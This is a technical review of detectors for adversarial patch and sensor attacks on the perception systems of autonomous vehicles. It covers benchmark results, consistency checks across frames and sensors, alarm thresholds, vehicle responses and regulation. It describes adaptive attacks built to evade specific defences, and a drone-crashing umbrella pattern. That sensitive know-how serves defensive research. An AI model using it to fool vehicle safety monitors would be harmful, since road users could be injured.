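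Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a defence by the AP of the attacked objects, but that measure covers only people. Jing and colleagues show images in which Jedi, PAD and NutNet blotted out faces and shop windows without affecting the detection of pedestrians. In a car, the AP for people would be the same whether a mask covered empty pavement, which is harmless, or a traffic light, which is not. A test for vehicles would have to measure the AP of every class that matters for driving, on both clean and attacked images.

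### Why naturalistic patches get through

Most patches look like bright abstract noise, which a passer-by might notice. To avoid this, *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) makes patches with a pretrained image generator. Instead of changing pixels directly, the attacker searches for generator inputs that produce a picture that fools the object detector, so the patch stays close to the images the generator normally produces. A later version, DM-NAP, uses a diffusion model. Zheng and colleagues tested a dog picture from the earlier method, labelled GNAP, and another from DM-NAP.

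| Attack | AP with no defence | With SAC | With NAPGuard | With NutNet | With PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (conspicuous) | 36.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 84.6% |

Naturalistic patches do less damage than other patches, but the defences also repaired a smaller share of it. With losses measured from the clean average of 92.7%, NAPGuard restored about three-quarters of the AP lost to T-SEA, but only 40% of the loss to GNAP and 13% of the loss to DM-NAP. This is a modest result for a method built for naturalistic patches, since Wu and co-authors reported that it improved AP at finding them by an average of 60.24%.

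Zheng and colleagues attribute the missed naturalistic patches to the detector's training data. They found little difference in frequency content between naturalistic and other patches, although a common explanation is that naturalistic patches lack the high-frequency detail that gives the others away. They then compared sets of patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is small when a standard image network extracts similar features from two sets. For patches made against DDETR, another transformer-based model, the distance between T-SEA and AdvPatch, both conspicuous, was 61. The distance from T-SEA to the naturalistic patches was larger, at 107 for DM-NAP and 119 for GNAP. The naturalistic patches were no closer to clean images than the T-SEA patches were, so a trained detector probably misses them because they differ from the patches it was trained on.

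The retraining results support this explanation. After training on part of the benchmark's own images, NAPGuard's AP against DM-NAP rose from 71.4% to 85.7%, and SAC's from 68.5% to 76.5%. Retraining also helped against patches left out of the training data. Against AdvCloak, SAC's AP rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, although Adyolo's rose by only four points. The average gain over three defences and seven attacks was 15.09 points. Detectors trained on one pixel attack showed the same weakness against another.

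Other methods try to avoid depending on known patches. Wang and colleagues start with boxes to which the object detector assigns low confidence. A hiding attack typically lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian below the usual cutoff of about 0.5, but not below 0.1, so a much lower cutoff recovers the box. They then search each box separately for anomalies, so that the rest of the image dilutes the signal less. Jing and colleagues use a multimodal language model to find regions that do not belong in the scene, and report an average AP above 90% on every object detector tested. Their system runs three large models in sequence on two high-end graphics cards. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines frequency analysis with adversarial training and reports an AP of at least 89.62% against several naturalistic patches.

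### Patches designed to evade the detector

Zheng and colleagues also ran a different adaptive attack for each type of defence. For NAPGuard and Adyolo, they added the defence's output to the attack's loss. For LGS, they rewarded smooth patches. PAD's segmentation model gives the attacker no usable gradient, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers.

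SAC was easy to bypass and PAD was the most robust. LGS was also vulnerable, because a patch can be smooth and still work. In the 2018 study, LGS was by far the most resistant of the defences compared, but that study used a different attack, which replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation. DIFFender did better than NutNet, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in DIFFender's diffusion model. Jedi and Zmask, which rely on high entropy and strong activations to find patches, were also relatively robust, because a patch that suppresses these signals loses much of its power to fool the object detector.

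The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is the most convincing, because it rests on a drawback that the attacker cannot easily avoid. But both already had a mean AP below 60% against static attacks. The case for PAD is weaker. A missing gradient makes a patch harder to optimise but not impossible, and an attacker may be able to substitute a smooth copy of the defence, as Lu and colleagues did with SafetyNet. Repeating published attacks is also a weak test, since the developers of a defence have little incentive to find the attack that breaks it.

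Byrd Victorica and colleagues attacked SpaNN by minimising

(1 − γ) · L(p) + γ · g(p),

where L(p) is the loss for hiding people with patch p, g(p) is SpaNN's average anomaly score, and γ sets how much the attacker values stealth. They trained five patches for each of seven values of γ between 0 and 0.95. Greater stealth lowered the detection rate, but the patches lost their effect on YOLOv2 faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them.

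This suggests a trade-off, though it may overstate SpaNN's strength. Thresholding and clustering are discontinuous and provide no useful gradient, so an attack using a smooth approximation of them might do better. The published detection rate also includes patches that failed to fool YOLOv2, so it does not give the bypass rate.

The same patches also evaded detectors that Byrd Victorica and colleagues had not targeted. NAPGuard was unaffected at most values of γ, but its detection rate fell sharply at γ = 0.95. Jedi's detection rate fell well below what its developers had reported for adaptive attacks, which conflicts with its good results in the benchmark. Part of this drop may be harmless, because this version of Jedi raises an alarm only if masking changes the object detector's output, and many of the stealthier patches no longer affected that output.

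## Consistency across frames, cameras and motion

A vehicle collects evidence that a single photograph lacks. It has successive frames of the same scene, cameras with overlapping views, a speed sensor, and often radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Physics also limits how far an object can move between frames. Detectors that use this evidence look for contradictions. For example, a patch on the back of a van may make an object detector report a person, but the van's motion across frames will not match a person's.

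### Checking a label against the object's motion

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard to catch attacks that change an object's label. It works on the output of the tracker and uses no pixels:

1. The tracker supplies a track, the sequence of bounding boxes b₁, …, b_N for one object. Each box consists of four numbers: the centre coordinates, the height and the width.
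2. A recurrent network with 50 memory units takes the boxes in order. At each frame it updates a summary of the track, gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁), so it never has to process earlier boxes again.
3. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class. The most probable class is c′.
4. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from the object detector's label c.

The four coordinates of a bounding box in each frame are informative about an object's class because classes differ in shape and movement. A pedestrian's box is tall and narrow, and it usually drifts towards the edge of the image as the camera vehicle approaches. A car ahead has a wider box that tends to stay near the centre.

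On BDD100K, a set of American driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of clean tracks. It checks every object separately, so a scene with 20 tracked objects would produce one false alarm on average. A version trained in the CARLA driving simulator and tested on BDD100K wrongly flagged 17%.

Accuracy levelled off after about five frames, which Man and colleagues equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had five frames a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Five frames from a faster camera would contain much less movement, so the network might need more frames.

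The attacks used patches to make the object detector YOLOv3 label a car as a person. The adaptive version minimises

‖Δ‖ + μ₁ · L_label + μ₂ · L_track,

where Δ is the change to the video. L_label falls as YOLOv3 becomes more confident that the car is a person, and L_track falls as PercepGuard does. The static attack sets μ₂ to zero. Patch sizes in the table refer to frames of 416 × 416 pixels. In the CARLA tests, the network also received the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object.

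| Attack | Data | Sensors the attacker controls | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, patches of 20 to 60 pixels | BDD100K | Camera | 99.6% to 100% |
| Adaptive, 20-pixel patch | BDD100K | Camera | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | BDD100K | Camera | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, projection over half the frame | BDD100K | Camera | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | CARLA with speeds | Camera | 99.4% |
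| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | CARLA with speeds | Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | CARLA with speeds | Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | CARLA with speeds | All three | 72.7% |
| Adaptive, projection over half the frame | CARLA with speeds | Camera | 96.9% |

Giving the network its own car's speed helps because bounding boxes show only relative motion. If one car follows another at 30 mph, the car in front barely moves in the image. An attacker then only has to turn its wide boxes into tall ones to make the track resemble a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary car. When the network's input includes its own car's speed of 30 mph, the track no longer fits a standing pedestrian. Relative speed from lidar helps less, since a growing or shrinking box already reveals it.

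The size of this benefit is uncertain. Man and colleagues compare 85.7% on real videos with 99.4% in simulation, and they report no result for adaptive attacks in CARLA without the speeds. The simulated data also had three classes instead of five, which makes confusion between classes less likely.

They then drove behind a truck with a 40-inch monitor on its back, and also tried a projector. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the monitor showed ordinary photographs of people while both vehicles moved at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. No optimised patch escaped detection, but the monitor was only large enough for 20-pixel patches, which had rarely escaped in simulation either. Man and colleagues estimate that a 60-pixel patch would need a 120-inch outdoor display costing about $40,000. A printed sheet would be far cheaper, but it could not change from frame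 to frame as their attack does.

### Adding size, texture and interactions

PercepGuard did less well when Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it for *PhySense*. It detected 95.9% of their attacks but had a false positive rate of 23.3%. Physical attacks often fail in some frames, which left gaps in the tracks. The gaps made objects seem to jump, so PercepGuard mistook some cyclists for faster vehicles. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but gaps also occur without an attack, for example when a lorry passes in front of a cyclist.

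Their own detector, PhySense, converts the flat boxes to three-dimensional ones and estimates each object's velocity and acceleration. At a frame rate f, the acceleration along one axis is

a(t) = f² · [c(t) − 2c(t − 1/f) + c(t − 2/f)],

where c is the position of the object's centre. The factor f² makes this estimate sensitive to noise. At five frames a second, an error of 10 cm in the latest position changes the result by 2.5 m/s², and at 30 frames a second by 90 m/s².

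PhySense combines four kinds of evidence about an object's class:

- **Size:** how common the object's length, width and height are in each class.
- **Texture:** fine surface patterns in eight small regions, which help to distinguish metal from clothing.
- **Behaviour:** actions such as turning left, which a recurrent network recognises from the object's motion.
- **Interactions:** relations such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist, which fixed rules identify when two objects are close or their paths are about to cross.

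A conditional random field, a model that labels all objects in a scene jointly, adds up this evidence. It treats each object k as a node and chooses the labels y that maximise

E = Σₖ [ A(yₖ) + w₁(yₖ) · B(yₖ) ] + Σ w₂(yₖ, yⱼ).

A is the support from size and texture, B the support from behaviour, and the last sum runs over interacting pairs. The learned weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how informative each kind of evidence is for a class. PhySense raises an alarm if its label for an object differs from the object detector's. If a patch made the detector label a van as a person, the van would still be five metres long, have metallic surfaces and have another car following it at a steady distance.

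On the driving dataset nuScenes and in the CARLA simulator, PhySense detected over 99% of attacked objects, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Many of the errors confused cars with trucks, which would rarely change how a vehicle should react. On KITTI, a smaller driving dataset, it raised no false alarms. It also recovered the correct label for about 98% of attacked objects. Size contributed most to this, and without it the figure fell to 70%.

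Some parts of PhySense provide no gradient, so Yu and colleagues built their adaptive attacks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate patches. When the search targeted texture and behaviour, 12% of the resulting examples got past PhySense at least once, compared with 7% when it targeted the final output. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the second search might succeed more often with unlimited time, because it has to run the whole system for every candidate.

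*VOGUES* (2024) applies the same principle to the parts of an object. It reconstructs the parts and uses a recurrent network to check that they behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 3.29%. Adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. Stronger perturbations are harder to produce, but not necessarily easier to notice, since nobody watches a car's camera feed as it drives.

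### Comparing boxes over several frames

Feature squeezing compares a classifier's outputs on an image and an altered copy. For an object detector, this means comparing two lists of boxes, which may differ in length. Chai, Lu and Velipasalar, in *Weighted Average Precision*, propose a distance for this purpose. They run YOLOv3 on a frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels, then match boxes that overlap sufficiently and have the same label. The distance D is a weighted average of four terms:

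- for matched boxes, the area that only one of the two covers, plus the difference in confidence;
- the area and confidence of boxes found only in the original;
- the area and confidence of boxes found only in the copy;
- the share of boxes without a match.

Each area m enters as m/(m + α), which reduces the influence of small boxes. Detections of distant objects often appear or vanish after a slight change to a clean image, and ordinary average precision gives them as much weight as the detection of a car directly ahead.

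On single frames from BDD100K, with seven bits per colour channel, the new distance was 72% to 73% accurate against five attacks, compared with 68% to 71% for average precision. Accuracy improved more when the detector flagged an attack only if D exceeded the threshold in three successive frames, which is stricter than a majority vote. This rule raised accuracy to between 91% and 98% with the new distance, and to between 84% and 93% with average precision.

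Part of this gain is hard to explain. With equal numbers of clean and attacked frames, a detector that is 72% accurate and makes independent errors could reach only about 91% under the three-frame rule. Errors in successive frames are usually similar, which should make the gain even smaller. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the mix of clean and attacked frames.

Chai and colleagues justify the rule by noting that a Kalman filter, the standard tracking method, predicts where an object should be and bridges a few missing or inaccurate boxes. An attack on one frame therefore seldom affects the car, so a detector can ignore it. This reasoning does not apply to end-to-end driving networks, which have no separate tracker.

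### Driving scores under attack

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks affected only the cameras. Each network drove a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic at 20 frames a second. Errors could build up because each network's decisions changed what its cameras recorded next.

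The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6² = 36.

Sahu and colleagues simulated three attacks: the acoustic attack that blurs the image, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and a digital attack that adds faint patterns to make object detectors report ghost objects. The digital attack changes each pixel by at most 4 or 8 of 255 brightness levels. Each cell below gives three driving scores, for attacks on every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame.

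| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.13 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60 | 70 / 100 / 60 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42 / 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.26 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |
| Ghost objects, 4 levels | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
| Ghost objects, 8 levels | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |

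Under constant blur, Transfuser had eleven collisions, ran three red lights and completed 65% of the route. Under constant strong interference, it got stuck after about three metres. Interfuser mostly did better, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a separate safety controller that limits its actions. These limits also made it so slow that it ran out of time even without an attack.

Blur is the only attack whose effect grew steadily with its frequency. The other scores are erratic, and Interfuser sometimes did better under interference than without it. The scores appear to come from single runs on one route, so one chance collision with a vehicle could cut a score by 40%. The evidence that blur is dangerous is strong, but the other attacks can't be ranked reliably from the table.

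Blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still led Transfuser into two collisions. The three-frame rule would miss this attack because it never blurs successive frames.

### AD2's detector

The detector, also called AD2, takes six images, from the left, centre and right cameras at times t − 1 and t. It needs no access to the driving network:

1. A small convolutional network reduces each image to a vector of 64 numbers.
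2. A spatial transformer compares the vectors from the three cameras, whose views overlap.
3. A temporal transformer compares the results for the two frames.
4. A final layer labels the current frame as clean, blurred, affected by interference or containing ghost objects.

Both transformers use attention, which updates each vector vᵢ with a weighted sum of all the vectors in the comparison:

uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp( (Q vᵢ) · (K vⱼ) / √d ).

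Q, K and V are learned matrices, d is the length of the vectors K vⱼ, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i. The weights let the network relate any camera directly to any other. Training should teach it which relations are normal.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD2 on 11,210 pairs of frames from one CARLA route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It classified every test pair correctly, while CyberDet, a detector that looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, was 98.1% accurate. AD2 has 1.1 million parameters and took 0.16 milliseconds per instance on a Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation GPU. CyberDet has 23.5 million parameters and took 0.26 milliseconds.

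The perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on other attacks, because training and testing used the same three. Sahu and colleagues also tried using principal components to find unusual images without training on attacks. This method separated blurred frames from clean ones, but frames with interference or ghost objects overlapped heavily with clean frames.

Even for clean frames, the test is too small to rule out frequent false alarms. The detector made no errors on 1,780 clean pairs, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence. At 20 decisions a second, that rate would mean about two false alarms a minute.

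It is also unclear how much AD2 relies on consistency. In some test pairs, the attack affected both frames. If an attack blurs every camera in both frames, the views still agree and nothing changes abruptly, yet AD2 made no errors on such pairs. AD2 may have learned what blur looks like. CyberDet's high accuracy supports this explanation, since CyberDet does not compare cameras or frames. Testing AD2 with one camera and one frame would settle the question, but Sahu and colleagues do not report such a test.

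None of these attacks was adapted to evade AD2. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would make hard to produce. This is plausible for an attacker who wants to shape individual pixels from the roadside. But a weaker blur may be enough to evade AD2, and an attacker could produce one by reducing the power, without any extra precision. The argument also does not apply to ghost objects, because that attack is digital. An attacker who can carry it out already controls the pixels and could optimise them against a substitute for AD2. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed attackers know nothing about the detector, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

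### Objects that never appear

PercepGuard and PhySense can only check objects that have a bounding box, so they cannot catch a hiding attack that works from the first frame. AdROD, another runtime detector, cannot catch it either, because it is triggered when a previously detected object disappears. Man and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's results with lidar, assuming that the attacker has not compromised both sensors.

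A second perception network can also provide a check. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object. Two results match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. If M results match, and the networks report N₁ and N₂ objects, the consistency score is

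C = 2 · (M/N₁) · (M/N₂) / (M/N₁ + M/N₂),

and the system flags images with a low C. Suppose that the object detector reports 10 objects and the segmentation network 8, of which 6 match. Then C = 0.67. If an attack adds 20 false boxes to the object detector's output, C falls to 0.32.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on BDD100K, using PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit. The detection AUC was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. The second network did not have to withstand the attack for detection to work. A perturbation made for one object detector nearly disabled a segmentation network with the same backbone, but the two networks made different errors, so their agreement score still fell.

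In these tests, the attacker targeted one network at a time. An attack on both could try to make their errors agree. The score also covers the whole image, so it can stay high when a single person goes undetected. If the segmentation network finds ten objects and the object detector misses only one of them, a pedestrian, C is 0.95. For one of the networks tested, even a threshold of 0.75 caused false alarms on clean images, so a usable threshold would miss this attack. Checking each unmatched object separately would catch it, but would also raise an alarm at every ordinary disagreement between the networks.

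### Attacks that remain consistent

An attacker can also leave an object's label unchanged and gradually alter its apparent movement. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) does this to drones that follow a person by camera. The person opens an umbrella whose adversarial pattern makes the drone's tracking box shrink. The drone treats the smaller box as a sign that the person is moving away, so it flies closer until it crashes or can be caught. When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking network, the attack brought the drone dangerously close in every physical trial. Xie and colleagues also designed the pattern to keep the boxes consistent across space and time, and they report that it can evade current consistency checks.

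Cars use different software, but the same weakness could affect them. If an attack made the car ahead seem farther away than it is, the car's label would still be correct, and its slowly shrinking box would look like that of a car pulling away. Nothing would trigger PercepGuard's alarm, because it compares only labels. A lidar or radar distance measurement would contradict the camera's estimate, unless the attacker also manipulated that sensor.

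## From a score to an alarm and a response

To use a detector in a car, a developer must set a threshold for its anomaly score, decide how many suspicious frames trigger an alarm, and program how the car responds.

### Setting the threshold

The usual threshold is a high percentile of the scores on calibration images, which are clean images kept out of training. With 2,000 calibration images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 1,900th-lowest score. The developer then measures the false positive rate on another set of clean images, because the threshold was chosen to give 5% on the calibration set.

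The second set should come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Kaur and Kantaros chose VisionGuard's thresholds using photographs from AdvNet, then filmed stop signs with a phone while approaching them in daylight. For a classifier of German signs, VisionGuard flagged 4% of clean photographs and 95% of attacked ones, but 14.2% of clean video frames and 77.2% of attacked ones. For a classifier of American signs, the false positive rate fell from 19% on the photographs to between 7% and 15% on videos of three kinds of sign.

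A change in weather or location can make the false-alarm rate much higher. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, trained detectors on simulated driving in dry weather and light rain. When the rain was heavier than in training, the detectors raised an alarm in at least 90 of 92 runs. Detectors trained on real footage of cloudy motorways raised an alarm in at least 49 of 50 sequences from sunny residential streets. These would all be false alarms for a detector meant to signal attacks, but Cai and Koutsoukos wanted them because unfamiliar conditions can also mislead the protected model. In one run, heavy rain made a distance estimate almost 9 metres wrong and the car crashed.

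### False alarms per hour

A camera running at 20 frames a second delivers 72,000 frames an hour. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector raises 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one a second. Reducing that to one an hour requires a rate of 1/72,000, or about 0.0014%. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take about 216,000 independent clean frames with no alarms. The camera delivers that many frames in three hours, but successive frames are nearly identical, so in practice the test would need far more video.

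Requiring three flagged frames in a row prevents fewer false alarms when errors come in runs. If errors were independent, the chance of three together would be 0.05³ = 0.0125%, which leaves about 9 false alarms an hour. If instead each wrongly flagged frame is followed by another 80% of the time, the overall error rate can still be 5%, but about 460 runs an hour last for three frames or more. In Cai and Koutsoukos's 20-frame-a-second simulation, the correlation between frame scores dropped below 0.1 only at gaps of more than nine frames.

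Most alarms will also be false because attacks are rare. If π is the share of frames under attack, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged frames that are really attacked is

πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f ).

Suppose a car meets one attack in 1,000 hours of driving, and the attack lasts two seconds. At 20 frames per second, 40 of the 72 million frames are attacked. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 36 of the attacked frames and 3.6 million clean ones, so only about one flagged frame in 100,000 was attacked. Even if the detector raised only one false alarm an hour, it would raise 1,000 for that one attack.

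### Majority voting

VisionGuard*, Kaur and Kantaros's extension of VisionGuard, tests each of the last T frames that show the same sign and raises an alarm if at least half of them look adversarial. Let a be the single-image detector's accuracy. If a exceeds 0.5 and errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, gives for a vote over L frames

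P(wrong vote) ≤ 2 · exp( −L(2a − 1)² / 2 ).

The vote is sure to beat a single frame once this bound is below 1 − a, which happens when

L > 2 · [ ln 2 − ln(1 − a) ] / (2a − 1)².

The formula gives 9.4 frames for an accuracy of 0.9 and 80.5 for 0.6. (Kaur and Kantaros print 4.69 and 40.24, which are half the correct values.) The bound is loose, so voting can help with far fewer frames. At an accuracy of 0.9, a majority vote over three independent frames is right 97.2% of the time.

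The next table shows results for the classifier of American signs. The videos lasted about 12 seconds at 30 frames a second.

| Frames | Flagged singly | Flagged by a 30-frame vote | Flagged by a vote over all frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 12.6% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 14.6% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Clean yield sign | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked stop sign | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
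| Attacked speed-limit sign | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Attacked yield sign | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Voting helped in most cases, but far less than it would have if errors were independent. A 30-frame vote on clean stop signs would then have been wrong on about one frame in a million, but it was wrong on 9.6% of them. The detector probably made the same mistake for long stretches of some videos, which voting can't correct.

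If a detector is usually wrong about a particular sign, voting over several frames makes its results worse. Kaur and Kantaros also tried the scheme with a detector that filters out digital noise. It caught 34% of attacked speed-limit frames when it judged each frame separately, but only 11% when it voted over all frames so far.

Voting takes only a few microseconds of computing time, but it delays the alarm. If an attack starts after a run of clean frames, as a projected attack might, a 30-frame vote needs about 15 flagged frames to change its result. That takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

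### Conformal prediction and a running total

Majority voting treats a frame just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, kept more of this information. They protected a simulated emergency braking system, in which a network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. The method relies on conformal prediction, which ranks each new score among the scores of clean calibration images:

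1. A variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a range of possible codes instead of a single one, produces N reconstructions of the frame. The codes also depend on the predicted distance. If an attack makes a nearby car seem far away, the reconstructions show a distant car and match the frame badly.
2. For each reconstruction k, the detector computes a p-value pₖ, the share of calibration images with a reconstruction error at least as large.
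3. It combines the p-values into M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε · pₖ^(ε−1) dε, which becomes very large when many of them are close to zero.
4. It updates a running total, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log M − δ), and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ.

Suppose δ = 12 and τ = 80. A clean frame with log M = 5 lowers the total by 7, though never below zero. An attacked frame with log M = 32 adds 20, so five in a row raise the total from zero to 100, which is above τ and triggers the alarm. If only one frame scores 32, three clean frames return the total to zero.

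The attack used FGSM to make the network estimate a distance close to 100 metres. In the example Cai and colleagues show, the estimate was almost 20 metres wrong and the car crashed. Across 100 clean and 100 attacked runs, the detector missed no attacks and raised no false alarms at any of six settings. The average delay was between one and nine frames, or 0.05 to 0.45 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 12.5 metres during the longest of these delays.

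The clean runs lasted about seven seconds each, or 12 minutes in total. With no false alarms in 12 minutes, the true rate could still be as high as 15 an hour, at 95% confidence. The two settings with 20 reconstructions also took 77 milliseconds per frame on a desktop GPU, too slow to keep up with a new frame every 50 milliseconds. The attack was static and digital.

If the p-values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 on clean frames, there would be a theoretical limit on how often M becomes large by chance. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge in their 2022 study that the p-values do not meet this condition, because all N reconstructions come from the same frame. A developer therefore has to choose δ and τ by trial and error on recorded driving.

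### Delay against false alarms

The 2022 study measured how much a stricter threshold delays detection. It tested the running total and a second detector, which uses a network trained to map clean images close to a single point. The second detector scores each frame by its distance from that point and combines the p-values of the last 15 or 20 frames. The delays below are counted from when the simulated rain exceeded the training range.

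| Detector | Threshold τ | False alarms in 108 clean runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 42 | 2 | 0.90 s |
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 49 | 0 | 0.99 s |
| Distance, 15-frame window | 13 | 2 | 0.67 s |
| Distance, 15-frame window | 15 | 0 | 0.77 s |
| Distance, 20-frame window | 16 | 1 | 0.60 s |
| Distance, 20-frame window | 17 | 0 | 0.66 s |

In each pair, adding up to 0.1 seconds of delay removed the remaining false alarms. The extra delay is worth accepting at these speeds, since a car at 100 km/h travels less than 3 metres in that time. But two false alarms in 108 seven-second runs is about ten an hour, and the test was too short to show how much more delay would be needed to reduce that to one an hour.

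### What the car does after an alarm

Suppose a share q of alarms is real, responding to a real alarm prevents harm H, and responding to a false one causes harm C. Responding is worthwhile if q · H > (1 − q) · C. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, responding to a real alarm must prevent about 1,000 times the harm that responding to a false one causes. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for mild responses and a much higher one for drastic ones.

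**Ignoring the frame** is the least disruptive response because the tracker can bridge a short gap, but it uses up part of the error allowance. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, derives a requirement that the system correctly detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. If an adversarial-example detector discarded 5% of clean frames, the object detector would have to be correct on all the others. Ignoring frames also fails against a patch that stays in view, since the car would discard every image of the sign.

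**Relying on other sensors** works when they can supply the same information. Radar can confirm a car is ahead, but it can't read a speed limit. A map may help with signs, and Hawkins mentions using the car's GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is.

Slowing down gives the system time to collect more frames, and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. The vehicle can also easily speed up again if the alarm proves false.

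**Stopping safely** is the most drastic response. In Hawkins's example, rejecting an image could put the whole vehicle into a safe state. But he warns that a car that stops for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and that unpredictable behaviour can prompt other drivers to overtake suddenly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that needless interventions by a monitor also make perception less available.

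There is little evidence on how well any of these responses works. Cai and colleagues ended each simulation at the alarm, so their results don't show whether the car could still have avoided the crash.

### Alarms triggered on purpose

If a car brakes at every alarm, an attacker can stop it, perhaps in fast traffic, with a pattern that triggers the detector. This is usually easier than fooling the protected model, because the attacker only has to raise one score rather than produce a particular wrong label.

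In the 2022 study, Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on an end-to-end driving network in 105 simulated runs with black lines painted on the road. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the lines caused a crash in only 69. In the other 36, an automatic emergency stop would have let the attacker stop a car that the lines alone did not crash.

Attackers can also exploit milder responses. If the car ignores flagged frames, a pattern that triggers the detector, placed beside a real stop sign, could make the car discard the images that show the sign. Repeated false alarms might also lead the manufacturer to raise the threshold, which would make a later attack easier to hide. Some attacks target a detector's processing time instead of its score.

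Requiring a second sensor to confirm the danger before an emergency stop would make this kind of sabotage harder, but the car would then respond less to real attacks that only the camera can reveal, such as an altered speed limit.

### What regulations and standards require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cyber security rules that manufacturers must meet to have a new vehicle type approved in countries that apply the regulation. The vehicle must have measures to detect and prevent cyber-attacks and to provide data for analysing them afterwards. The manufacturer must continually monitor for attacks, including on vehicles already on the road. It must also respond within "a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authorities at least once a year.

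Monitoring a whole fleet could help with the base-rate problem. A sticker on a sign affects every car that passes, so genuine alarms would cluster in one place while random errors would be scattered. A faded or unusual sign could produce a cluster too, but an engineer could check it.

The regulation does not set a detection rate, a false positive rate or a maximum delay. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor, but does not name adversarial examples. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, which could include adversarial examples. For falsified sensor data, UNECE suggests comparing different sources of information, much as the consistency checks do.

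ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate. In the 2022 edition, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added a clause on the operation phase. According to the official summary, the guidance applies to activities during operation as well as design and testing (ISO, 2022). The standard fits deliberate attacks less well. In the earlier edition, now withdrawn, ISO classed intentional alteration of the system's operation as "feature abuse" and excluded it (ISO, 2019).

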